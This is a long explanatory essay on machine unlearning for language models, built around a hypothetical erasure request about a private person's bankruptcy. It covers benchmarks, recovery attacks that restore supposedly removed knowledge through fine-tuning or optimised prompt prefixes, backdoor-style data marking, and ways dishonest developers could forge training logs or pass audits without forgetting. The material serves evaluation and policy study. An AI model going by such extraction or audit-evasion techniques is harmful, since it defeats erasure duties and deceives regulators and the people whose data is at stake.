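| Gemma4-31B | None | 0 | 100% | 81.4% |
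| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.57 | 89.7% | 74.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.70 | 90.0% | 71.2% |

Gemma's perfect score is worthless, because the model also lost every neighbouring answer and all measured ability to reason. The minimum cut does much less harm, but it leaves some chains intact and works less well on longer lists. On Qwen, the average score over five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. The search also misses some chains. Because it favours removing the model's lowest-confidence facts, it would tend to remove rare ones, which in Lindqvist's case could be facts about other private people. A court would be unlikely to choose which facts to erase by the model's confidence in them.

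### One matter in a person's life

Lindqvist may not want the model to forget that she was a bookbinder. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tests this kind of selective forgetting with 1,024 invented people, whose occupations the model should forget while remembering their university subjects. The benchmark pairs occupations and subjects so that neither predicts the other. Facts about real people are less independent, and Lindqvist's trade is one of the facts from which her bankruptcy can be inferred.

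Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, used real subjects, including Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, with 25 facts for each. They asked the models three types of question. For Lindqvist, a direct question would be whether she went bankrupt, a reverse question would be who went bankrupt in the town in 1999, and an indirect question would leave out her name and require several steps of reasoning.

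After a small Llama model was made to unlearn the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster with RMU, direct questions recovered only 2 of the 25 facts. Adding indirect questions raised the number to 17, and reverse questions alone recovered 24. Someone who tested only direct questions would have concluded that the method worked.

The method that Peleg and colleagues propose did far better. After it was applied to four subjects in succession in the same Llama model, the share of facts that at least one question could elicit fell from 95% to 3%. Accuracy on the closest permitted questions, such as other facts about the shuttle, fell from 44.0% to 38.7%, whereas it was 17.3% after gradient ascent with retained data. But the method builds suppression into the parameters by training the model to reply that it can't verify the information, so a low score doesn't show that the facts are gone.

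Methods that only push the model away from the right answer don't control what replaces it. After some of these methods were applied, a question about Spears produced gibberish or a different, invented scandal. If erasure replaced a model's statement that Lindqvist went bankrupt with a false claim that she had committed fraud, it would leave her worse off, with a new complaint about accuracy.

### A whole person

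A request to forget someone entirely seems easier to state. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) defines it as removing every fact associated with the person. For the actor Jackie Chan, the paper's example, one such fact is that he starred in *Rush Hour*, which is also a fact about the film.

Jin and colleagues had to separate what a model should forget from what it should keep for 200 famous people. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Their benchmark, RWKU, contains 13,131 tests of forgetting and 11,379 tests of neighbouring knowledge, and gives the unlearning method only the target and the model. The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people targeted one at a time. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the right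 answer appears in the response.

| Method | Questions about the person | Sentences about the person with gaps to fill | All neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 85.9 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 39.1 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 33.4 | 72.6 |
| Refusal training | 13.4 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| An instruction in the prompt to act as if the model had forgotten | 1.9 | 26.2 | 55.7 |

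The prompt produced the lowest scores on forgetting, although it changes no parameters. After refusal training, the model declined most questions but could still fill in most of the blanks. A method can therefore do at least as well on answer-based tests by suppressing information as by removing it. NPO also lowered the score on a general trivia test from 53.5 to 41.2, and gradient ascent began to break the model when the researchers removed 30 people together, while a large developer could receive thousands of requests. The 200 people are among the most famous in the world, so the results are weak evidence about someone with 35 pages.

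Namesakes are another problem. Jin and colleagues usually add a short description to the name to identify the target, but this doesn't guarantee that the method will affect only that person. The closest evidence is the *Challenger* test. When Peleg and colleagues trained models without examples of other uses of the word, most methods also damaged answers about unrelated things such as the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. RMU reacted to "Challenger" only when it was capitalized. Similarly, a model might no longer be able to say anything sensible about a dentist who is also called Mara Lindqvist. Including examples of other uses reduced the problem for most methods, but a developer may not know which namesakes exist.

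Unlearning may also remove a person's name but leave the story. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) finds that gradient ascent affects proper nouns more than the common nouns that usually describe people. In an example from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), several methods had supposedly removed an invented author, but the models still reconstructed the author from a combination of attributes, without the name. The paper's own method produced a different, fluent name. That counts as success for an invented author, but with a real bankruptcy it could attach the event to someone uninvolved. The paper also reports harm to an invented author who was supposed to stay, Jaime Vasquez. He writes true crime, but after NPO the model's output described him as a fiction writer.

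*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes small image classifiers with a separate entry for each person that a developer can delete. The classifiers predict attributes such as age group from photographs of faces. For each person, an external memory stores a *prototype*, the average of the numbers the classifier computes from that person's photographs. To forget someone, the software deletes their prototype and briefly retrains the classifier, using one new photograph of that person and photographs of the people whose prototypes remain. "Data-absent" means only that this step does not reuse the person's full original set of photographs.

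In a test on family albums, Fan and colleagues removed five people from a classifier. An attack that tries to tell whether a photograph was in the training data then scored 0.52, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the classifier still scored 82.0 on the forgotten people's photographs, down from 86.2, while a model retrained without those people scored 50.9. The classifier had apparently kept much of what it learned from them. Fan and colleagues warn that deleting a prototype doesn't show that the parameters hold nothing about the person.

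The design separates namesakes because every photograph is labeled as showing a particular person. Web text has no such labels, so to copy the method, a language model's developer would have to work out before training which Mara Lindqvist each page is about, and then keep a register of everyone. That register would itself be a collection of personal data.

### Works, subjects and styles

"Who's Harry Potter?" (2023), by Eldan and Russinovich, was an early attempt to remove a famous series of books from a language model. As Wu and colleagues describe the method, engineers first train a copy of the model further on the books. A word that becomes more likely in the copy is probably characteristic of them, so the method lowers its score:

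new score = P_original − α · max(P_copy − P_original, 0)

Suppose the original gives "Hermione" a probability of 0.6 after "Harry's friends Ron and", and the copy gives it 0.9. With α = 2, the new score is 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. A word that the copy makes less likely keeps its original score, so the model can continue with an ordinary name.

The method did badly in Wu and colleagues' tests of deep unlearning. By the time it had erased 80% of the facts it needed to remove, it had kept only 7% to 21% of the others, depending on the model. The version they tested also changes the choice of words during generation and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

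Its target is a poor match for copyright anyway. Jin and colleagues report that the original test used 300 prompts about the *Harry Potter* universe, and that the aim was to make related content difficult to generate. A model could fail all 300 prompts and still continue a chapter word for word when given its opening. It could also lose every sentence of the books and still explain in its own words who Hermione is. In the lyric case, a method aimed at the song as a subject might remove the title, the writer and the story but leave the chorus.

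Researchers have also tried to erase concepts from image generators, including unsafe content and, in one study that Wu and colleagues mention, white breasts on birds. Such a visual feature appears in many kinds of picture, and there is no list of the training pictures it came from. The same is true of a painter's style. Copyright doesn't protect style, so an order to forget one would give the painter more protection than the law does, and it could affect pictures by everyone who works in a similar way. A particular painting is a better target. Mickey Mouse is a harder case, because the law can protect a recognisable character, and CommonCanvas learned to draw him from other people's photographs.

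### Capabilities

Most work on removing capabilities comes from AI safety research. Li and others published the best-known benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), in 2024. It has several thousand multiple-choice questions, written by experts, on hazardous knowledge in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Jin and colleagues, the forget set consists of scientific papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. Separate tests of general knowledge and fluency show what else the model has lost. The benchmark is a proxy because it tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and a low score doesn't establish that the model can't help in another way. RMU's failure on reverse and indirect questions about the *Challenger* is also a reason for caution, though that test concerned historical facts.

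*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) gives a more basic reason. Even after a developer has removed a route for making a dangerous chemical, a model may reconstruct it from ordinary chemistry. Removing the ordinary chemistry as well would harm students and doctors, and might even lead the model to a different dangerous route. This is the same problem as deep unlearning on a larger scale, but here nobody can list the premises from which the model could work out the route.

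Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable data points. The shop's record fits that description, but the bankruptcy is more like the chemical, because a model can put it together from harmless pieces. They also observe that the law treats deletion as either complete or absent, while tests can only support a claim about probability.

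For Lindqvist, the corresponding capability is identifying people from scattered clues. Journalists, genealogists and fraud investigators use the same skill, which is largely ordinary reasoning. Removing the ability to recite lyrics would be easier to describe, but it would also stop the model from reciting hymns and folk songs in the public domain.

### When the prompt supplies what the model lost

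*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that erased knowledge can return through the prompt even after exact unlearning. A model needs no further training to use information and definitions that a user enters. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger but leaves the concepts of "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can then define a tiger as a big striped cat and ask questions about it. Removing "striped" would prevent this, but then the model could no longer recognise a zebra.

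Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent forbidden uses also needs to filter prompts and answers, and they expect such filters to be imperfect. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and excludes privacy. It is strongest for capabilities, where a description of the task may be enough to restore much of what the developer removed. It hardly applies to a lyric, because general knowledge doesn't determine the exact words of a chorus, so the user would have to enter them.

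A fact about a person can come from the prompt, the model's parameters or both. If someone pastes an article about Lindqvist into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the bankruptcy comes from the user, and its appearance in the answer is no evidence that the developer failed to erase it. If someone enters only the town, the trade and the year and the chatbot replies with her name, the name must have come from the parameters, unless the chatbot searched the web. If the user enters facts 2 to 4 from the chain, the model needs only her trade to complete it. Judging an erasure therefore requires looking at the prompt as well as the answer.

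### Where could a court draw the line?

A court could name a fact precisely, for example that Mara Lindqvist, a former bookbinder in a certain town, went bankrupt in 1999. But other facts that the model stores may imply it. The pages that don't name Lindqvist count as personal data only because together they identify her, so breaking that connection should be enough, and the developer could keep the history of the town's only bindery. A duty to remove every fact that helps imply the bankruptcy would go further than privacy law requires, and could cover reporting that the exception for freedom of expression protects. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a copyright duty would need a different unit.

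A court can name a person just as easily, but a whole person is usually too large a unit. Article 17 applies to particular data on particular grounds, so a developer may have to erase Lindqvist's bankruptcy but not other information about her. Some facts also concern several people. If her bankruptcy ruined a supplier, it is part of the supplier's history too, and the supplier may want it known. Forgetting the whole person makes sense only if the developer has no right to keep anything about them, which is more plausible for a private individual than for a public figure such as Stephen King.

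For works, the line copyright draws around protected expression is unclear in some cases, but it is still clearer than the boundary of "everything about *Harry Potter*". The law draws no such line for capabilities, and neither Lindqvist nor the rights holder has a legal claim to the removal of a general skill. A regulator could demand such a removal for public safety, but that would be a different duty.

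An engineer also needs to know what the model must keep. Peleg and colleagues argue that this determines what the model has to forget, and most of the methods they tested improved when the training examples closely marked the boundary between the two. An order about the bankruptcy would therefore have to specify whether the model may keep facts about Lindqvist's trade, the closure of the bindery and the dentist with the same name.

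## What would prove that a model has forgotten something?

Suppose a court orders a developer to remove Lindqvist's bankruptcy from a model and lists what the model may keep. The developer later reports that the work is done, and someone has to check. If the model mentions the bankruptcy in reply to a neutral question, with web search switched off, that is strong evidence that the bankruptcy hasn't been removed. A thousand answers that don't mention it are much weaker evidence of removal, because the model may still mention it in reply to the next question.

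### Counting clean answers

The simplest check is to ask the model many questions and count the disclosures. If it discloses the bankruptcy in a share p of its answers, the chance that N independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

After 3,000 clean answers, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the disclosure rate is below about 0.1%. That allows up to about 1,000 disclosures in a million similar queries. If fifty people a year ask about Lindqvist, she can expect at most about one disclosure in twenty years, which may satisfy her. The owner of a hit song would want a much lower limit, and establishing a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million clean answers.

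The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that the tester draws the questions at random from those that users will ask, but neither assumption is safe. A tester who asks 30 questions 100 times each has 3,000 answers but only 30 questions. If none of the 30 brings up the bankruptcy, about 10% of the questions in the same pool might still do so. The pool may also leave out questions that would bring it up, such as the reverse questions in the *Challenger* test. An attacker will look for a question that succeeds rather than choose at random, so a rate per query is a poor measure of resistance to extraction, though it is a fair measure of accidental disclosure.

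For the lyric, a tester who can see token probabilities can calculate the chance of an exact continuation instead of sampling. This removes uncertainty about that prompt and wording, but not about others. No number of prompts can establish exact unlearning, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, requires two distributions of models to be equal.

### Looking for traces of a page

*Membership inference* tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. It usually relies on the model's loss, which tends to be lower on training texts. After unlearning, the loss on the removed pages should be similar to the loss on comparable pages that were never in the training data.

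The loss to expect from a model that has forgotten a text depends on the text. A model that was not trained on the licensed lyric page may still predict the chorus easily, because fans quoted it elsewhere. The proper comparison is therefore with a model retrained without the removed pages, but hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large language model.

Error rates make a single case hard to settle. Suppose a test flags 60% of pages whose influence remains and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the odds were even beforehand and the test doesn't flag Lindqvist's page, there is still a 30% chance that the page's influence remains (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95)). If a developer handled 10,000 deletions perfectly, the test would still wrongly flag about 500 of them. Real tests may be much worse, as Morris and colleagues predict for current models. If a test couldn't detect the page before unlearning,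 failing to detect it afterwards doesn't show that the unlearning worked.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, get firmer results by testing the method instead of one person's case. In each run, the auditor secretly picks half of a set of candidate data batches. The developer's software trains a model using only that half of the candidates, then unlearns them. Using only the final model, the auditor guesses which batches were in training. If the unlearning worked, the guesses should be right about half the time. The auditor repeats this over many runs and converts any success beyond chance into a lower bound on ε, the quantity that certified removal is meant to keep small.

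On small images and Shakespeare's text, methods with a mathematical guarantee produced very low bounds. Methods without one, such as raising the loss on the forget set, often produced bounds above 50 or 60, so almost nothing limited what the model could reveal about the removed data. A high bound refutes a developer's claim, but a low bound doesn't prove it, since a better auditor might guess more successfully. The audit also requires repeatedly training the model and making it unlearn data, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a commercial chatbot.

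A less demanding approach uses *canaries*, random pieces of information that a developer plants in the training data and later tries to extract. Grasshoff and colleagues note that this works only for someone who controls the training, and that the results depend heavily on how the tester designs the canaries and prompts.

All of these tests look for traces of a text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that a text can be absent from the training data while the fact it states is still in the model. Lindqvist's developer could pass a membership test on all thirty named pages and still have a model that infers the bankruptcy from the other five.

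### What benchmarks measure

Researchers often combine several tests into a benchmark. An influential one from 2024, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, has six criteria. The first three reflect what the owner of the data wants, and the rest what the company running the model wants:

1. The model doesn't reproduce the removed text.
2. It can't answer questions about that text.
3. Nobody can detect that the text was in the training data.
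4. The model still performs well on other material.
5. The method also works for large amounts of text.
6. It still works when requests arrive one after another.

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on language models with 7 billion parameters. For the news test, they took a model released before certain BBC articles appeared, trained it further on the articles, and then used each method to remove some of them. They also trained a reference model without the removed articles. The table shows some of the results. The first, second and last columns measure how much of the right text or answer appears in the output. The privacy score is zero if the removed articles are as hard to detect as in the reference model, negative if their loss is still suspiciously low, and positive if it has become suspiciously high.

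| Model or method | Removed text reproduced | Questions about removed text | Privacy score | Questions about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Eldan and Russinovich's method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |
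| Subtracting the changes from extra training on the text | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |

The reference model never saw the removed articles but still scores well above zero on them, because some wording and answers are easy to guess. A score of zero therefore doesn't indicate perfect erasure. Gradient ascent reached zero only by ruining the model, so its good privacy score also means little. NPO with retained text kept much of the model's usefulness and nearly stopped it from reciting the articles, but the model still answered questions about them, and their abnormally high loss showed that someone had removed them. Usefulness fell further when the researchers removed more text or made four removals in succession.

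These are old models, and some later methods do better, but the criticism of benchmarks still applies. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that 82% of 72 papers from that year judged success by one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. When they made small, harmless changes to such questions, for instance by linking what should be forgotten with what should be kept, some supposedly forgotten information came back. In other cases, the model had lost far more of its permitted knowledge than the benchmark indicated. Fixed questions also encourage researchers to design methods that pass those particular questions.

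Another objection to MUSE, from *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), is that its questions cover only a very small part of the sentences that a method has to remove. For a song, a benchmark like this might test one verse and miss the chorus.

Choosing a better score is also difficult. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) cites work by Dorna and others that found no single measure that was both faithful and robust, and adds that the usual measures rely on ordinary questions and leave out hostile prompts. Measures can be tested on models whose training history is known. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures on 30 small models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. A faithful measure should separate the two groups. A court could reasonably ask for a check like this before relying on a score.

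*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing a forgetting benchmark is not in itself evidence that the information is inaccessible, since someone may reach it by a route the benchmark didn't test.

### Trying to bring the knowledge back

In a recovery test, the tester tries to make the model output information that was supposedly removed, often by training the model a little more. If the information returns too easily, the unlearning method probably hid it without removing it.

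The difficulty is to avoid teaching the model the answer. Deeb and Roger's solution is to collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The developer unlearns all of them. An attacker then trains the model on four fifths of the facts (628 of them) and tests it on the remaining 157. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after this training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

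For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, including RMU, which had looked strong on ordinary questions. This was in versions that did little damage to other knowledge. Most of the information had apparently stayed in the parameters.

Even a model that knows nothing would have a recovery rate well above zero, because the questions had four possible answers and guessing scores about 25%. Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then removed them. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35% on this set, while a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same training. Those two methods may have removed the information, or at least this attack couldn't recover it. Facts from a short additional round of training therefore seem easier to remove than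 facts from the original training, so benchmarks that teach a model something in order to remove it, including MUSE's news test, may make a method look better than it is.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on some facts wouldn't uncover the others.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that recovery tests can also mislead in the opposite direction. They took a model older than TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and trained it on questions about some of those authors. It then did better on questions about the others, despite never having learned anything about them. The questions evidently had patterns that made the answers easier to guess. A tester who saw the same improvement after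 unlearning might wrongly conclude that the model still held the information.

Prompts can also supply the answers they appear to recover. One attack adds 100 optimised tokens to every question. Feng and colleagues calculate that these tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, while the answers that the attack "recovered" on one benchmark amount to about 1,430 bits. To test whether the tokens could be supplying the answers, they optimised such a prefix on a model overfitted to the benchmark's answers and gave it to the ordinary version of the model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, with no unlearning involved. The attack's success also depended on the form of the question. Against an unlearned model, it nearly restored the original accuracy when the model only had to pick a letter, but barely helped when the model had to write the answer.

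A recovery test therefore needs a control that never had the information. If retraining the model without Lindqvist's pages is too expensive, the tester can apply the same procedure to invented bookbinders and count how many fictitious bankruptcies it "recovers". Deeb and Roger's version is also hard to use in privacy cases, because the tester would need to train on hundreds of other removed facts, which means processing the data of people who had asked for erasure.

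Researchers can also look inside the model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) finds that a model's answers can pass a forgetting test while its internal activity still contains recoverable traces. It recommends comparing that activity with a retrained model's and checking whether any remaining difference is random or structured. This test is stricter than reading answers, but it again requires a retrained model.

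### The same parameters from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why inspecting a model's parameters, even with full access to them, can't prove that a developer left an example out of training.

Each training step averages the changes that a small batch of examples would make to the model's parameters. If two examples would move a parameter by 1 and 5, the average is 3. Two others that would move it by 2 and 4 also average 3, so either pair gives the parameter the same new value. A model has too many parameters for a perfect match to be likely by chance, but a developer can search for a batch that comes very close. A checker also has to tolerate small differences, because repeated runs differ slightly depending on how computers round numbers.

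A dishonest developer could use this to forge a training log. For each batch that contains Lindqvist's page, the developer looks for a batch without it that has nearly the same effect, and records that one instead. An inspector who recalculates each step gets the next recorded set of parameters. The log now describes a plausible training run without her page, though the model hasn't changed. Thudi and colleagues found such substitutes for standard models and datasets, but not for a large language model.

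If the same parameters can arise with or without the page, no one can tell from the parameters alone whether the model was trained on it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm correctly. The definition of exact unlearning also applies to procedures, not to a single finished model.

The conclusion matters most if the duty is to erase specific training examples. If the duty is to erase the fact of the bankruptcy, a model that still reports it has not complied, whichever pages it learned from.

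### Proving that the procedure ran

Cryptography offers a way to audit the process without handing over the data. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a protocol with three kinds of proof:

1. When the developer trains the model, it publishes *hashes* of the data and the parameters. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer also publishes a proof that the agreed training method turns that data into those parameters.
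2. After a deletion request, the developer runs the agreed unlearning method and proves that it ran correctly.
3. The developer adds the record's hash to a permanent list of deletions and gives the person a proof that it is there. Every later update must come with a proof that no record on the list is back in the training data.

Anyone can check these proofs without seeing other people's records. Because the developer commits to the data in advance, it can't secretly change the record of that data when a request arrives. For the same reason, a developer can't simply add the protocol to a model it has already trained without it.

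The cost is the main obstacle. The table gives times for tiny models trained on 100 records with ten values each.

| Calculation | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Removing 10 records by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Removing 10 records by subtracting their recorded updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Removing 10 records by raising their loss | 53 s | 20 s |
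| Training a neural network with four hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The neural network in the last row has roughly 50 parameters. Eisenhofer and colleagues didn't try to optimise the proof system, and faster ones may exist, but a model with billions of parameters is at least tens of millions of times larger than this network.

The proof shows only that the developer ran the agreed method, not that the method works. Raising the loss, the method here that takes the least computation to prove, is a form of gradient ascent, which did badly in many of the tests on language models. Subtracting recorded updates doesn't reproduce retraining. A valid proof for either method could therefore accompany a model that still holds the information.

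The protocol also depends on a correct forget set. Each record has a unique identifier, so the same text from another source counts as a different record. Eisenhofer and colleagues do not cover the case where a developer adds a deleted record back under a false name, since an honest person might have submitted the same data. The protocol would suit the shop's record about Lindqvist. For the lyric, it could certify the removal of the licensed page even though the other 500 pages stayed in the training data.

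### Passing a test without forgetting

Developers have reasons not to erase data fully, because retraining costs money and unlearning can make a model worse. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest provider controls the whole training process. Such a provider could alter the data or the logs, or adjust the final model until it passes the auditor's tests.

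Some checks try to work around this by letting people mark their own data. A user plants a hidden pattern in the data that makes the model respond oddly to a secret trigger, then tests whether the odd response is gone after deletion. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, later research showed that a dishonest provider can game this kind of check too. It also wouldn't have helped Lindqvist, who couldn't have marked the pages about her because other people wrote them.

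The auditor can make cheating harder by keeping the questions secret and choosing them only after the developer has handed over a fixed copy of the model. The auditor also has to make sure that users get the same model, which Eisenhofer and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Even if the developer is honest, Xu and colleagues note that the information can survive outside the parameters, in a search index, a cache or a chatbot's saved memories, and return after a later update. A test of one version of the model doesn't cover these other places or later updates.

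### Who has to prove it, and to whom?

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the controller must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles. Lindqvist can therefore send a request without first proving that the model holds her data. In a 2023 case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, the Court of Justice applied this rule to a lawsuit and held that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate. By the same reasoning, a developer who claims to have erased something should have to prove it, though the Court has not ruled on this for an AI model.

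In practice, the burden may still fall on Lindqvist. Grasshoff and colleagues observe that people usually discover their data in a model by using it, and that tests from outside can wrongly suggest that the model holds none of their data. Lindqvist has no general right to inspect the parameters or the training logs, but Article 58 lets a data protection authority demand information, carry out audits, and get access to a controller's data and equipment. Her best route to an inspection is a complaint to the authority, provided it has staff who can run the tests.

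In copyright cases, the rights holder normally has to prove the copying, as GEMA did against OpenAI and Suno. Proving that a company disobeyed the court's order could be harder. If OpenAI filtered the nine lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers but left the model's parameters unchanged, GEMA could no longer show the violation by asking ChatGPT for the lyrics. GEMA would need a court to order an inspection or the disclosure of evidence, which EU law allows when a claimant has already presented reasonable evidence.

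The law doesn't say how strong the proof must be. Grasshoff and colleagues find no standard mechanism for verifying unlearning, and the EDPB's list of documents for an anonymity assessment comes without a passing score. Xu and colleagues propose a rule that a regulator could adapt. The parties set limits before testing, and the developer passes only if:

V ≤ ε, Q ≥ η and D ≤ κ

V is how much of the target information remains, Q is how well the model still performs, and D is how much the removal changed unrelated material. The conditions must hold for every agreed route to the information, every kind of attack and every test date. If someone skips a test, the claim counts as unsupported. The rule makes omissions visible, but the parties still have to agree on ε, η and κ.

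What counts as good evidence depends on what the developer claims to have done:

| The developer's claim | Best available support | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users no longer see the bankruptcy | A large random sample of realistic questions, with an upper limit on the rate | Disclosures above the agreed rate |
| Nobody can extract it from the parameters | Failed attacks by skilled testers with full access; always provisional | One successful recovery that the controls can't explain |
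| The method removes the influence of training examples | A mathematical proof, plus audits that fail to refute it | An audit bound above the promised ε |
| The developer retrained without the listed pages | A cryptographic proof, or an inspector who supervises the training | A listed page in the data that the developer used |

Having an inspector watch the retraining is the only method in the last row that a large developer could use today, though it is less elegant than a cryptographic proof.

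In 2025 CNIL started a project called PANAME with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and other partners to develop a software library for testing whether AI models leak personal data. Shared software would make results from different developers easier to compare and would help authorities that can't write their own attacks, but someone would still have to decide how much leakage is too much.

*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) describes the Machine Unlearning Research Hub, a website where Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy collects other people's research on whether models can forget songs, for use in licensing talks and policy debates. Castle rightly warns musicians that a promise to leave their work out of future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten it. Houghton doesn't mention the hub running any tests of its own.

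A rights holder could run a basic test alone. Suppose that, with the same prompts and settings, the old version of a music generator produced a song's melody in one of every four attempts and the new version produces it in none of 300. The rate has then fallen from about 25% to below 1%. The rights holder would need someone with access to the model itself to find out whether the developer changed the parameters or only added a filter.

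## How could an enforceable erasure duty be worded?

An engineer who receives an erasure order needs to know what to remove, by when, and how someone will check. The four clauses in this section specify these points in different ways. They are illustrations, not existing law, and their numbers are placeholders.

### Deleting the source data

> *Illustration 1.* Within one month of a valid request, the developer must delete from its training data every item the request identifies. It must not use these items in later training, and within 18 months it must withdraw every model it trained on them.

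This works well for the shop's record about Lindqvist, and an inspector can also check the dates on which models went out of service.

The clause is less effective for the bankruptcy. Lindqvist has to identify the pages herself, and the newspapers still publish them, so the next web crawl will collect them again unless the developer keeps a list of blocked addresses. That list is also a record about her, and it does not block copies of the articles at new addresses. The rights holder has the same problem with unlisted copies of the lyric.

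A developer could also evade the clause by having the old model write millions of pages of text and training its successor on them. The successor's training data would include none of the listed items but might well mention the bankruptcy. The clause should therefore cover text that the developer generates with a model it has to withdraw. The burden on other people is fairly small. They lose whatever else the model could have learned from the deleted pages, and customers have 18 months to move to a new version.

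### Unlearning after the data are gone

Deleting data promptly makes it harder to correct the current model, because most unlearning methods need the examples they are meant to remove. A developer that collects requests for months and processes them in one batch has to keep the data all that time. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides a person's risk into the risk that someone steals the stored data and the risk that someone recovers the data from the model. Both risks accumulate over time, and the paper's method, RELOAD, lets the developer end the risk of theft immediately.

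Before deleting anything, the developer saves the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, g(all). The total loss is a sum over examples, so the developer can later work out the deleted examples' share without having them:

g(deleted) = g(all) − g(remaining)

RELOAD then has three steps:

1. Change the parameters once in the direction that raises the loss on the deleted examples.
2. For each parameter, divide the size of its entry in g(deleted) by the size of its entry in g(all). Newatia and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign that the parameter fits the deleted examples closely. Reset the parameters with the lowest ratios.
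3. Train the model on the remaining data until it works well again.

In one test, researchers used RELOAD to remove a random 10% of the training images from an image classifier. The classifier's accuracy on those images came within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's, while the nearest competing method in the main comparison was 13 points away. On the TOFU benchmark, which tests language models on invented authors, RELOAD worked when removing 1% of the authors. At 5% and 10%, the model forgot them but did not recover its usefulness.

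The method has no formal guarantee, and the saved gradient takes up about as much space as the model because it contains one number per parameter. The gradient may also reveal something about the people who asked for deletion, since other researchers have reconstructed training images from gradients. Newatia and colleagues reply that those attacks need information an attacker would not have here, and most of the reconstructed images are unrecognisable. But if only Lindqvist has asked for deletion, the subtraction yields a gradient that depends on her examples alone. A regulator should at least ask whether that gradient is also personal data.

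### Limiting one person's influence

> *Illustration 2.* The developer must prove that all training examples about any one person, taken together, change the probability of any training result by at most a factor of 3, apart from an allowance of one in a billion.

This is differential privacy with a person as the unit, and a factor of 3 corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. It protects even people who never request erasure. A developer could also respond to a request with certified removal to the same standard, where a method exists.

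The limit is very strict for someone who appears on many pages. Splitting it evenly leaves each of Lindqvist's 36 items about 0.03, compared with VaultGemma's 2.0 for a single sequence. A version of the clause for works would leave each of the lyric's 501 pages about 0.002. Limiting a person's total contribution directly would waste less of the allowance. A messaging service with user accounts can come close to doing this, but a developer that trains on the open web can't.

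The evidence of compliance would be a mathematical proof, an inspection of the code and an audit that fails to refute the proof. A developer could still weaken the protection by counting each account as a separate person, or by restarting the limit with every new model. If each model is allowed a factor of 3, ten models trained on the same data could together allow a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The clause would therefore have to limit the total over all releases. The protection also makes the model less capable for everyone else. The model loses rare facts first, including some that people want others to know, such as which local doctor treats a rare disease.

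### Deleting the whole model

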